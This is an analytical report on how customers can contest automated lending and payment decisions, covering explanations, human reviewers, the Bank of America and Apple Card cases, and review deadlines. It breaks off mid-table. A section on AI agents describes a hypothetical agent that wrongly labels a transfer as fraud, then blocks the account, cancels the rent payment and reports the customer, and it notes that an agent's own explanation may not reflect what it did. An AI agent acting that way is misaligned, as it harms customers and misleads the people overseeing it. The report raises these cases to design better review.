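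The approval of a very similar applicant does not by itself show that a refusal was wrong. If an applicant at €2,200 gets the loan and one at €2,190 does not, and we think such similar people should be treated alike, then one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval. We may also be mistaken that they should be treated alike, since some sharp lines are justified. For example, a lender can refuse a 17-year-old and accept an 18-year-old who is otherwise the same.

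Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. The clearest is proof of a wrong entry in the data. If the driver proves that he earns €2,800 and the lender's model accepts him at that figure, the lender can uphold the refusal only by rejecting its own model's decision.

A customer can also offer evidence the model didn't consider, such as the payslips of the woman who had missed two payments while in hospital. The paper proves that using more evidence doesn't make decisions wrong more often on average, provided the lender makes the best possible prediction from the evidence it has. But lenders rarely have a model that can process such evidence, so in practice the customer has to persuade an employee that it changes her chances of repaying.

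The last kind is disagreement among equally good models. A lender that retrains its model from a different random starting point can get one that is just as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains a hundred such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whichever decision is correct, so a lender that picked one of the hundred at random would have at least a 30 per cent chance of deciding her case wrongly.

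This evidence is weaker than the other two. Seventy of the hundred models still refuse her, so the lender has a reason to look again but hardly a reason to approve the loan. The method also fails in the driver's case because the proof assumes that the data are correct. All hundred models would receive the same €1,800, and all hundred might refuse him.

### Enough to start a review, or enough to win it

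Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for the information a customer gets. It can be enough to trigger a review, because it shows a serious possibility of error, or enough to overturn the decision. They use the first, less demanding standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify a reversal. This explains part of the difference between the two papers. The table applies both standards to the cases above.

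| What the customer has | Reason to suspect an error? | Ground for reversing the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of principal reasons that includes income | Only if he knows what this lender normally accepts | No |
| A ranking of factor weights | No | No |
| "With €400 more income" | No, and it may mislead him | No |
| "With an income of €2,200" | Yes | Yes, once he adds his payslip |
| A copy of the recorded data | Yes | Yes, once he adds his payslip |
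| A split among equally good models | Yes | Doubtful, unless the split is close to even |
| Payslips and a letter about a hospital stay | She knew the facts already | Yes, if an employee may depart from the score and accepts them |

Neither Article 22(3) of the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive requires the customer to meet even the lower standard, showing that an error is likely, before the lender must review her case. The standard still matters because it affects whether she asks for a review and whether the reviewer knows where to look. If the driver replies only that his income isn't low, a reviewer who opens the payslip will find the mistake in a minute, but one who just runs the software again will get 580 points again. How much a vague explanation harms the customer therefore depends on how good the human reviewer is.

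Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already entitle customers to see their recorded data, run a limited number of test queries on the model, submit further evidence and learn how far equally good models disagree. They add that lenders should not treat standard explanations alone as adequate compliance. The claims about data and further evidence are well founded, since the GDPR gives customers a right of access and a right to express their view. The claim about disagreement goes much further, because a lender would have to build dozens of models it would never use. It also fits poorly with the Court's hint in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it may be enough to tell customers how different data would have changed the result. The Court required an explanation that the customer can understand and use, but the explanation need not win her case.

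### Where counterfactuals succeed

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, expected them to help people both understand and contest decisions. Huang and Grote point out that a lender can produce a counterfactual cheaply, without revealing how its model works, and that a customer needs no statistics to understand it.

The defence is strongest for discrimination. A woman who learns that she would have got the loan as a man, with everything else unchanged, has a serious complaint even if the model predicts accurately. The objection that an explanation cannot show whether the model was right doesn't apply, because her complaint is about the reason for the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside.

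The lender chooses which counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to approval, to send the customer. Lenders that select counterfactuals for their practical use will tend to leave out characteristics she cannot change, which are the ones she needs for a complaint. Huang and Grote point out that a model may reject someone only for a combination of characteristics, so that changing either her sex or her ethnic origin makes no difference but changing both does. With three protected characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and each further characteristic roughly doubles the number. Many models don't contain protected characteristics and rely on stand-ins, such as a postcode in a segregated city. A customer who learns that another postcode would have helped still has to show what the postcode stands for.

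Counterfactuals can also help someone whom a generally accurate model fits badly. Huang and Grote describe a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets often contain little iron. The man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. In lending, the freelancer from the earlier example might learn that he would have been accepted with a salaried job. He could then send ten years of tax returns to show that his income is steady. Both men need to know why the pattern fails in their case, which the explanation doesn't tell them.

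Huang and Grote propose letting customers put several questions of their own to the model, to make counterfactuals more useful for contesting decisions in general. For wrong data they prefer the simpler check of the recorded entries, but such questions would help the driver too. If he enters an income of €2,800, which he believes the lender already has, and the system accepts him, he knows that something on file must be different. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same kind of access, so the critics and the qualified defenders agree on this point.

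Someone who can ask the model enough questions may be able to reconstruct it or infer other people's data from it, so lenders would have to limit the number of questions. Applicants might also learn which answers to give to get approved, although a lender that checks payslips is fairly safe from invented incomes. And many customers would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who understand both the model and the law and can help customers choose their questions. They leave open how much it is reasonable to spend on this. For a £500 loan, a case worker's time could easily cost more than the lender would earn in interest, while printing the recorded income on the refusal would cost almost nothing.

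## Does the human reviewer correct wrong decisions?

A reviewer will easily correct a misread income like the Leipzig bus driver's, but only if they look at the payslip that proves the error and are allowed to act on it. It is much less certain that reviewers improve on the software when the data are right and the question is whether someone will repay. In lending studies, people have sometimes added useful information and sometimes done worse than the software alone. In two US enforcement cases, involving Bank of America and the Apple Card, companies did not properly investigate a great many of the customer complaints they received.

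### From the request to the answer

Suppose the driver writes to the lender that his income isn't low and asks for someone to check it. A customer service employee will probably read the message first and may send back a few paragraphs on how scoring works, as the Berlin bank did when its customer asked for reasons. To get a review, the message has to reach someone who assesses loans. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes how banks leave unclear applications to risk analysts. These analysts are the obvious people to handle review requests, since they already work with financial records.

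The reviewer then has to decide what to check. Lyons and colleagues describe two kinds of review of government decisions in Australia. In a merits review, the reviewer asks whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace it. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the process was lawful, and can at most order the original decision-maker to decide again. A bank employee can review a refusal in either way. If he only checks that the software ran as intended, he will uphold the decision to refuse the driver, because the scorecard correctly gave 90 points for a monthly income of €1,800. He will find the mistake only if he asks how much the driver actually earns.

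To spot the error, the reviewer needs the documents as the driver sent them. The recorded income, the points and the total of 580 on his screen are consistent with each other. He can see the error only by comparing the screen with the payslip, so his file has to include the original upload and anything the driver has added since.

New evidence of income is easy to use, because the reviewer can correct the entry and have the software score the application again. A letter about a hospital stay is harder, because the scorecard has no place for it and the reviewer must judge how much it changes the odds of repayment.

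The lender determines whether the reviewer may act on that judgement. The EU guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer with the power to change the decision, but a lender can define that power narrowly. An employee who may correct data but may not approve anyone scoring below 600 could help the driver, but would have to turn the hospital patient away however convincing he found her letter. This probably does not satisfy the guidelines, since he cannot change the decision in her case.

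The GDPR does not require the lender to give reasons when it answers. In Australia, a person who may appeal against a government decision can request a statement of the factual findings, the evidence for them and the reasons. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. According to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary on a research website, Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors that produced a score from the institution's reasons for acting on it. In the driver's case, the lender could write that his payslip shows €2,800, that it had recorded €1,800, and that his corrected score is 630. A letter stating only that the lender has carefully reviewed the case and upholds its decision would not show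 him whether anybody had opened the payslip.

### Where a challenge breaks down

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) divides the obstacles to contesting an automated decision into five types. The table applies these types to the borrowers in the earlier examples.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | An example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The customer does not know why the lender decided as it did | The Berlin bank sends general information about scoring |
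| Explanation without evidence | She has a reason but cannot verify or challenge it | The driver reads that his income is too low, but not which income the lender recorded |
| Evidence without forum | She has proof but nowhere to take it | An American has the bureau correct her record, and the lender need not reopen her application |
| Forum without standards | Someone hears her appeal, but no criteria tell him when it should succeed | A card issuer's employee reconsiders refusals by telephone as he sees fit |
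| Standards without remedies | She wins and nothing changes | A credit bureau admits an error and leaves the record as it was |

Stewart points out that research and regulation focus on opacity. EU law goes somewhat further for borrowers, since Article 22 of the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive both give them a way to have a decision reviewed. But neither specifies which findings require the lender to reverse a refusal. Colorado law prescribes how a reviewer must work, but not when the reviewer must change the result.

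Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in seven fields including credit and insurance, to see what decides the outcome of a challenge. Of these, 120 had ended in a decision by a court or regulator, or in a settlement. Plaintiffs who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 per cent), while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Six of the eight unsuccessful cases with evidence were complaints against online platforms, which US law shields from liability.

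We can learn little from these figures about reviews inside a bank. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, because people with good evidence are more likely to sue. He coded all the cases alone, although he recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same result on access to evidence in 47. The coding rules may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway. There were also only eleven cases without evidence. The figures support only the point that a challenger with nothing specific to say seldom wins.

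The classification covers structural barriers, so it has no type for a reviewer who has the evidence, criteria and power to reverse a wrong decision but still confirms it. Experiments can measure how often this happens.

### Do people correct the software or confirm it?

The least encouraging result for human reviewers comes from a randomised experiment in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that loans underwritten by algorithm earned 10.2 per cent higher profits and had 6.8 per cent lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on low-risk, less complex loans, so the algorithm's lead must have come from the riskier, more complex ones. Yet the banks in the ECB's workshops reserve their riskier applications and more complex products for people.

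Lenders judge a decision by its profit, however, and a refused customer may see it differently. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earned the bank £300, a default lost it £3,000, and 90 of every 100 applicants just below the cut-off would have repaid. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 of those 100 with no better judgement than chance. On average 18 repay and two default, so the bank earns £5,400 and loses £6,000, a net loss of £600. By the bank's measure the overrides were a mistake, although 18 people who would repay now have their loans. If the reviewer can pick a group of 20 with only one defaulter, the bank gains £2,700. The overrides are therefore profitable if the reviewer's judgement is even slightly better than chance.

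People can have such insight if they see something the model didn't. *Second Opinions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses data from LendingClub, an American lending platform whose staff verify some borrowers picked at random. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those whom staff verified got significantly higher interest rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the model's prediction. Because the borrowers were picked at random, this is fairly good evidence that the staff had noticed real risks. But they improved the decisions in the lender's favour. Repayment records can't tell us whether they would be as good at noticing that a refused applicant is safer than her score suggests.

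What the software shows the reviewer also makes a difference. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview in Arizona State University's ASU News, describes a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at spotting cases in which the highlighted factors didn't fit together, and their overrides were more effective. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. The experiment is apparently the one published in *Management Science* as *The Power of Disagreement*. If the result holds elsewhere, how often employees override the algorithm is a poor measure of their performance, since two groups can override equally often and one of them can be right much more often.

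Workload may undo the advantage. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, studied loan officers at a large American credit union who could use "soft" information, meaning impressions and circumstances that a form doesn't capture. When the officers were busy, using it led to worse loans. The letter about the hospital stay is soft information, and a busy reviewer may give it too much or too little weight.

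Research on courts, where judges receive scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing, is similarly mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, reports a study in which judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. They may have deferred to the score or independently agreed with it, and only a comparison with judges who hadn't seen it can show which. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Other studies found that judges often overrode the recommendations, and one found a group of judges who outperformed them.

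People also tend to intervene in the wrong cases. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, adds that people often misjudge when to override an algorithm even if they have information it lacks. Review on request has an advantage over general monitoring because the customer picks out the case and can say what is wrong with it. The advantage is smaller if the customer doesn't know what is wrong, like the driver with his list of principal reasons.

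Overrides can also be unfair. *Discretion in the Loop* reports that Kentucky judges using a pretrial risk score were more likely to override a low-risk rating when the defendant was Black. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same danger in lending. Software may flag its uncertain predictions and leave those decisions to an employee. If it predicts that an applicant will repay, but the employee refuses her because of something associated with her ethnic origin, she is worse off than with the software alone. The employee may also approve an applicant whom the model misjudged because it had little data on people like her. The paper notes that a small share of decision-makers can recognise such cases and outperform the model on both accuracy and fairness, but that nobody knows how to identify these people in advance.

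An employee who reviews a refusal at the applicant's request can hardly make them worse off by overriding it, but he can still favour some applicants over others. Campbell and colleagues list a shared identity between officer and borrower among the biases likely to affect lending, and a reviewer may find an excuse more believable from someone whose life resembles his own.

None of these studies followed reviewers who looked at a refusal because the customer had objected. They show how people respond to a score they are shown. In a review on request, the reviewer also has the customer's explanation, the lender has already announced its decision, and somebody has usually had to pass the request on.

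### Bank of America's unemployment cards

In 2020 Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 American states. When a cardholder reported a payment she had not authorised, federal law required the bank to investigate in good faith. Until late September, its investigators could compare where the payment was made with her home or habits, look at footage from the bank's cash machines and contact her. After the number of reports rose sharply, the bank introduced an automated fraud filter on 28 September, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). If a report matched any of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and, in most cases, froze the cardholder's account.

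The filter was therefore deciding the complaints. The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports that the bank had denied by June 2021 based on the filter alone. Nobody investigated because, according to an internal presentation from September 2020, determining fraud would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". Review on request attracts banks because it saves staff time, but here the bank saved time by leaving staff out of the review as well. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

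In California, cardholders had little chance of getting a person to correct the mistake. Until March 2021, the bank generally required anyone with a frozen account to prove their identity again through the state's employment department, which was answering and resolving only 1 per cent of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made an exception only for people in particular hardship who complained through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press and whose complaint reached its executives.

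The bank also used the filter to overturn its own investigators' findings on more than 11,000 older Californian reports that it had already paid, and took the money back. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only if the cardholder asked for reconsideration.

The CFPB's order forbade the bank to deny such reports or freeze such accounts based solely on an automated filter, and required it to consider all relevant information, including its own records. The bank also had to work out compensation for everyone affected, except people whom a state agency had found ineligible for benefits, and let them claim more by submitting evidence to an independent administrator. It had to pay a $100 million penalty and, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, another $125 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank supervisor.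 Hill (2026) reports in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* that the OCC has since ended its own order.

### The Apple Card disputes

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple designed the phone feature for reporting wrong charges, and Goldman was supposed to investigate the reports. A customer tapped "Report an Issue", chose a type of problem and sent a ready-made message. From June 2020, Apple's system replied to certain types of problem with a link to a second form and a request for a little more information.

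Tens of thousands of customers never completed that second form. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple, the company did not send their disputes to Goldman, and neither firm investigated or contacted them again, although the CFPB considered their first message a valid complaint. Nobody had made clear to them that there would be no investigation without the second form, so they would reasonably have thought a review was under way.

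Goldman also mishandled many of the disputes that did reach it. Four days before the launch, its board had heard in a presentation that the disputes system was "not fully ready". The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) attributes the mishandling to widespread mistakes by Goldman's technology, procedures and staff. Goldman was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and 145,000 letters on the outcome. It held customers liable in tens of thousands of cases of alleged unauthorised use without a reasonable investigation first.

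The Apple Card case is weaker evidence about human reviewers and algorithms than the fraud filter, because it did not begin with software overruling a customer. It is still useful evidence about the earlier stages of a review, which the experiments leave out, because even an excellent reviewer would have made no difference to a dispute that stopped at an unfinished form.

Like Bank of America, Goldman and Apple settled without admitting or denying the findings. As part of the remedy, Goldman had to write to customers whose disputes it had received before 22 September 2021 and had not settled with a credit, tell them that it might have been wrong, and give them 120 days to ask for a new investigation. This spared the bank from reopening disputes that customers no longer cared about, but customers who wanted a new investigation had to complain a second time. Goldman also had to pay $19.8 million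 in redress and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The CFPB ended its order against Apple on 22 September 2025, according to the bureau's case page, *Apple Inc*.

### What makes a second look independent

The simplest safeguard is to have a different person review the decision. An underwriter who reviews his own refusal has an earlier judgement to defend, but Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive doesn't prevent him from reviewing it. After a refusal by software alone, any employee is new to the case. He is still not very independent if his manager measures him by how many files he closes in a day, and the credit union's experience suggests that he will then read the customer's letter badly.

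Fresh evidence probably matters more. If the reviewer has only the data the model had, he has no good reason to prefer his own view, since software did better than human underwriters in the car-loan experiment. He can help by finding what the software missed, such as the figure on the payslip or the reason for two late payments. LendingClub's staff seem to have added information in this way. A lender should therefore ask customers who request a review for documents. If a customer sends none, the lender should still check the originals it holds, because she may have already uploaded the proof, as the driver had.

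It is harder to decide whether to hide the score. A reviewer who reads "580, refuse" before anything else may look for reasons to agree. But the loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's signals made better overrides, and Colorado requires the reviewer to understand the main factors behind the output. The lender can address both concerns by having the reviewer read the documents, note the main facts and write down a provisional view before opening the score and the recorded data. In the driver's case, the reviewer would write "€2,800" and then see €1,800 on the screen.

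One laboratory result suggests that people hold on to a view they have already formed. *Man and machine* reports that participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. A reviewer may therefore also cling to a wrong first impression when the score is right. A lender could have the reviewer look more closely when the provisional view and the score differ, without letting that view replace the score. Even if the score is hidden, an employee who handles only contested refusals knows that the software refused everyone on his list. A lender could mix in some approved applications, but this would take more staff time.

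Written reasons let others check whether the reviewer actually examined the case. An employee who clicks "confirm" on 3,000 refusals can't state what he found in each file, and Bank of America could not have named any fact about a cardholder beyond the indicator that her report had matched. A stock paragraph would defeat the purpose, since software can produce one for any number of cases. The reasons have to mention the customer's own evidence and explain why it did or didn't change the result. For a small loan, two sentences are enough if one of them gives the income the reviewer found on the payslip.

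## When does a review come too late?

A review comes too late when the bank's mistake has already caused the customer a loss that a new decision can't reverse. How quickly that happens depends mostly on what she needed the credit or the account for. The legal deadlines take little account of this and give banks from a few weeks to three months. When an AI agent has carried out several steps on its own, a reviewer may correct the step the customer complained about but leave the others in place.

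### What a reversal gives back

If a reviewer approves a wrongly refused credit card after a week, the customer has lost a week and perhaps an introductory offer. The Leipzig bus driver can still use his €6,000 after someone finds the misread payslip, unless he needed the money by a certain date.

A review usually comes too late for people buying a home. Suppose a couple in Cologne has found a flat that the seller will hold for three weeks. The lender's software refuses them a mortgage because it counts a loan they have already repaid. They ask for a review the same day, and after four weeks an employee corrects the mistake and approves the mortgage. By then the seller has found another buyer, and the couple have spent €2,500 on a surveyor and a lawyer. They can still use the approval for a different flat. Software probably refuses few full mortgage applications by itself, since the banks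 in the ECB's workshops automated only small retail loans. But many lenders let software answer the first enquiry, and a wrong refusal at that point can delay buyers just as long.

A customer with a blocked account gets all her money back when the bank lifts the block, but she cannot pay her rent in the meantime. In Germany, a landlord can generally end a tenancy without a notice period once the tenant is two months behind on rent. Unblocking the account afterwards does not reverse the termination.

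The costly mistake with payments is often letting a fraudulent one through. A fraudster who gets into a customer's online banking can send €9,000 by instant transfer, which arrives within ten seconds in the euro area, and move it on within minutes. A reviewer may conclude the next day that the fraud filter should have stopped the transfer, but the bank can only ask the recipient's bank for whatever is left. EU law normally requires the customer's own bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, so she may get her money back even if nobody recovers the payment. That rule generally doesn't help her if the fraudster persuaded her to make the transfer herself.

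### The legal time limits

The table sets the deadlines beside these harms, assuming that software alone made the decision.

| Decision | What a reversal restores | What may remain | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused card | The card | A wait, a missed offer | GDPR: one month, in some cases three; Colorado's October draft: 45 days |
| Refused mortgage | The chance to borrow | The loss of the house, fees already paid | The same |
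| Blocked account | Access to the money | Rent arrears, late fees | GDPR: the same; EU payment complaints: 15 business days, in exceptional cases 35 |
| Completed payment | Only what the recipient's bank can return | The loss, borne by the customer or the bank | EU: refund of unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day |

The GDPR requires the bank to answer "without undue delay" and within a month at most, so a customer who can't pay her rent could argue that three weeks is far too long. But the regulation sets no shorter period for urgent cases, and the bank may add two months if requests are complex or numerous. A one-month wait from 31 January may make her miss only February's rent, but with the extension she could miss March's and April's too.

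In Colorado, the wait can be longer than the 45 days in the table. A customer who first learns of her right to a review from a notice sent on the last permitted day, the 30th after the decision, could wait 75 days or more. The draft's presumption in favour of reviewing irreversible denials of basic needs doesn't shorten the wait, and even a 45-day review can come too late to prevent an irreversible loss.

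When a bank blocks a card or online access on suspicion of fraud, the EU's Payment Services Directive requires it to tell the customer no later than immediately afterwards, unless security or another law prevents this. The bank must lift the block once the reasons for it no longer exist, but the directive sets no deadline for checking whether they still do. In Britain, a bank that suspects money is criminal can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal holds the money for up to 31 more days, which a court can extend. These limits apply to the agency, so the bank can still take its time re-examining the alert from its own software.

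The American rules on disputed electronic payments, which applied to the cardholders at Bank of America, deal with delay better. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, and can take up to 45 days only if it provisionally credits the disputed amount first, so that the customer has her money while she waits. This is harder to copy for refused loans, because a provisional credit would be the loan itself. But a bank that blocks an account could still let the customer's rent payment go out while it investigates.

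### When an agent takes several steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out in several steps using other systems. Singapore's UOB already has 30 internal agents that support staff in customer checks, fraud detection and customer service, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*. Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, surveyed 20 large financial firms and found that 30 per cent were using agents and 25 per cent were piloting them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026).

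Suppose a woman's sister sends her €7,000 to repay a private loan, and the bank's fraud software passes the transfer to an agent. The agent gathers her transactions, labels the transfer as suspected fraud and blocks her account. It then cancels the standing order for her rent and reports her to a fraud prevention agency.

Under the GDPR, whether a step counts as a decision depends on its effect on the person. Gathering the transactions changes nothing for the customer, but the block does, and so does the report, because other firms may refuse her over it. The agent has therefore made at least two decisions in one run, and she may know of only one. If an employee has to approve the block, the earlier label may matter more. An employee who approves every block the agent proposes relies on the label much as lenders relied on the SCHUFA score. However, that case involved two separate firms, and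 the Court of Justice might not apply the same reasoning to steps inside one bank. A bank has an interest in calling the last step the decision, since an employee's click there could be taken as human involvement in the whole run.

The next table shows what a reviewer needs for each step, and what happens if he only lifts the block.

| Step | What the log must contain | After the bank lifts the block |
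|---|---|---|
| Gathers transactions | The entries and documents as the agent received them | Nothing to undo |
| Labels the transfer as suspected fraud | The label, the entries behind it, the version of the model and its instructions | The label stays and may cause another block |
| Blocks the account | The permission under which the agent acted, and the time | Undone |
| Cancels the standing order | The command to the payment system and its reply | Next month's rent fails as well |
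| Reports her to the fraud prevention agency | A copy of the report and its recipient | The entry stays until the bank has it removed |

A bank can restore the entries in its own database, but if the information has reached another organisation, the bank has to send a correction and hope that the recipient acts on it. If the reviewer doesn't know that the agent sent a report, he won't correct it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, mentions logging every interaction between an agent and other systems. Such a log would show the report. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can give plausible reasons that had little to do with what it did.

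The reviewer also has to start from the agent's first step. Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, warned that agents can compound errors across steps. If the label is wrong, every later step follows correctly from it, so a reviewer who checks only the block will find it consistent with the file, as the driver's score of 580 was.

A review can also come too late because the log is gone. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't cover fraud detection, while a fraud record can last six years. If a customer learns of the record when another bank refuses her two years later, her old bank may still have the transaction but no longer have the log of the agent's steps.

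### The Hong Kong paper and one response to it

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, published a discussion paper on agents in banking in November 2026. It covers how banks should govern agents, who should answer for them, and whether the industry needs a central register of trusted agents, according to The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026). Kerry Thornhill, the student who also commented on Colorado's rules, describes the paper in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*. The paper gives the HKMA's preliminary views and creates no new obligations. The HKMA proposes that banks tell customers about their use of agents, offer them human assistance and review, ensure meaningful human oversight, and keep records that let others trace what an agent did.

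Hong Kong already had a form of review on request for generative AI. Better Regulation's *HKMA enhanced consumer protection in the use of GenAI by authorized institutions* summarises a 2024 circular under which customers should be able to opt out and ask for human intervention "as far as practicable" in the early stage of deployment. If a bank can't offer an opt-out, it should at least let customers request a review. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) quotes an HKMA official as saying that the authority will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a problem in a bank's controls.

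In the response, Thornhill proposes a test for such reviews. The customer must be able to identify an important reason for the agent's action, investigate it by feasible means, and get a reasoned answer from someone who can act on what the customer finds.

Thornhill applies it to an invented applicant, Mei Lau, who earns HKD 24,000 a month in salary and HKD 6,000 from a continuing service contract. The loan requires an income of HKD 30,000. In one version, the agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her. The notice identifies the excluded income, so she can explain the payments. A reviewer then reads the bank statements and the contract and withdraws the ground for refusal, without needing to know how the model works. But the lending decision is still pending at the end, so Mei does not yet have a loan.

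In the other version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes contracts with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's contract has 30. She asks why the bank counts the whole payment as zero. The reviewer has no documented reason for the rule, so he asks the department responsible instead of inventing one. The bank's refusal stands and her objection stays open. The nurse whom a bank turned down for moving house would be in the same position.

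The proposal would help with the agent that blocked the account, because the reviewer would have to write a short record linking the objection to the evidence and to the effects of the original action, and so would have to notice the cancelled standing order. Thornhill wants banks to link to existing records instead of copying whole logs, which keeps the cost down, although nobody has measured that cost or tested the method with customers. Both versions deal with a refusal that the bank can still reverse. The test can show that a review was thorough, but even a thorough review won't recover a payment that has already left the bank.

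### Checking first where nothing can be undone

The harder an action is to undo, the weaker the case for relying on later review. A small calculation shows why. Let *e* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *k* the share of wrong decisions that a prior check would catch, *U* the harm that a later review can't repair, and *c* the cost of the check, including the customer's wait. The check is worth making if

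*e* × *k* × *U* > *c*.

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a check catches half of the errors and each check costs €15, then checking is worth the cost only if *U* exceeds €1,500. The couple in Cologne lost €2,500 in fees alone, so each check on a refusal like theirs would be worth €25. For a card that arrives a week late, *U* might be €20, and the check would be worth 20 cents. This calculation favours later review, since it assumes that every wronged customer asks for one in good time.

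Regulators in Asia have begun to reason in a similar way. Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said that the right degree of automation depends on a process's purpose, its risk and the consequences of error, according to the Hong Kong news report *金管局阮國恒：前沿AI風險不容低估* (etnet, 2026). In October, Taiwan's financial regulator proposed sorting agents into four risk levels by the data they can reach, the effect of their actions and how much they can do alone. *銀行AI會失控嗎？*, a report on the proposal by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gives the example of an agent that summarises complaints, which becomes riskier once it answers customers itself. Banks would also have to be able to stop an agent and restore the earlier state. But the proposal concerns the security of banks' systems, and a bank that grades actions by their effect on itself would probably rate a blocked account as mild, because it can lift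 the block at any time.

The main argument against prior checks is that they delay every customer, including the large majority whose cases the bank decided correctly. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and its filter misses 50 frauds of €3,000 each. Holding every payment for a human check could save at most €150,000 a day, but it would cost customers about €1 million if each delay cost them just €1. Some delays also do harm that can't be undone. A house buyer whose deposit arrives a day late may lose the house. Leung called it unrealistic for humans to review every intermediate step of an agent's work.

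Faster reviews also weaken the case for checking first. A vice-president of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, said that a process using AI agents had cut investigations of payment complaints from more than 20 days to four, according to the Chinese edition of The Business Times' article on UOB, *大华银行首席财务官：不能“放任”人工智能代理处理客户的毕生积蓄* (2026). The figure is the company's own and doesn't show whether the investigations were done well. If they were, a four-day review could restore a customer's blocked account before the rent was due, but it would still be too slow for an instant transfer.

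Delay is a strong reason not to check every decision, but a bank can choose which decisions to delay. It can check mortgage refusals before sending them and approve other applicants immediately. A software agent can gather documents and prepare a payment without supervision, then wait for an employee to approve a large transfer to a new recipient. British law already allows a bank that reasonably suspects fraud to hold an outgoing payment, but only until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order.

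When fraud is suspected, the software has to block the account before an employee reviews the case, because a fraudster may empty the account while the employee is still reading the file. The bank can then have an employee examine every block within a day, without waiting for a complaint, and let rent and wages through in the meantime.

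## How many customers ask for a review, and who are they?

Review on request can correct a mistake only if the customer asks for it, so its value depends on what share of customers ask. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive requires banks to publish that share or report how often reviewers change a decision. Evidence from related processes suggests that few people ask. Americans appeal fewer than 1% of the medical claims that some health insurers deny, and many people have mistakes in their credit reports that they may not notice without help. It is harder to say who asks, because that varies by process.

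### What a low number of requests can mean

Suppose a lender refuses 3,000 applicants in a month and 150 of them ask for a review, the same rate as in the earlier example. Most of the others may have thought the refusal was fair, or the lender may have mentioned the right to a review late in a letter that few people finished. The count would be 150 either way, so a regulator would also need to know how many customers saw the offer and how many of the uncontested refusals were wrong.

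A regulator that doesn't know how many customers ask for a review must start by asking the lender, which the GDPR empowers it to do. Often a complaint prompts it to ask. Hamburg's commissioner, for example, learned from complaints that a card company was refusing customers with good credit. A lender that makes its request form hard to find will probably receive fewer requests and fewer complaints, and so attract less attention from the regulator.

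### One in four found an error, with help

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured how many Americans had something to contest in their credit reports. Its researchers picked 1,001 consumers at random. A study associate went through each person's reports from the three national bureaus with them and helped them look for mistakes. The researchers encouraged participants to dispute any error that might affect their credit score, then drew the reports again and compared them with the old ones. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results:

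| Outcome | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged an error that could affect their score | 262 | 26% |
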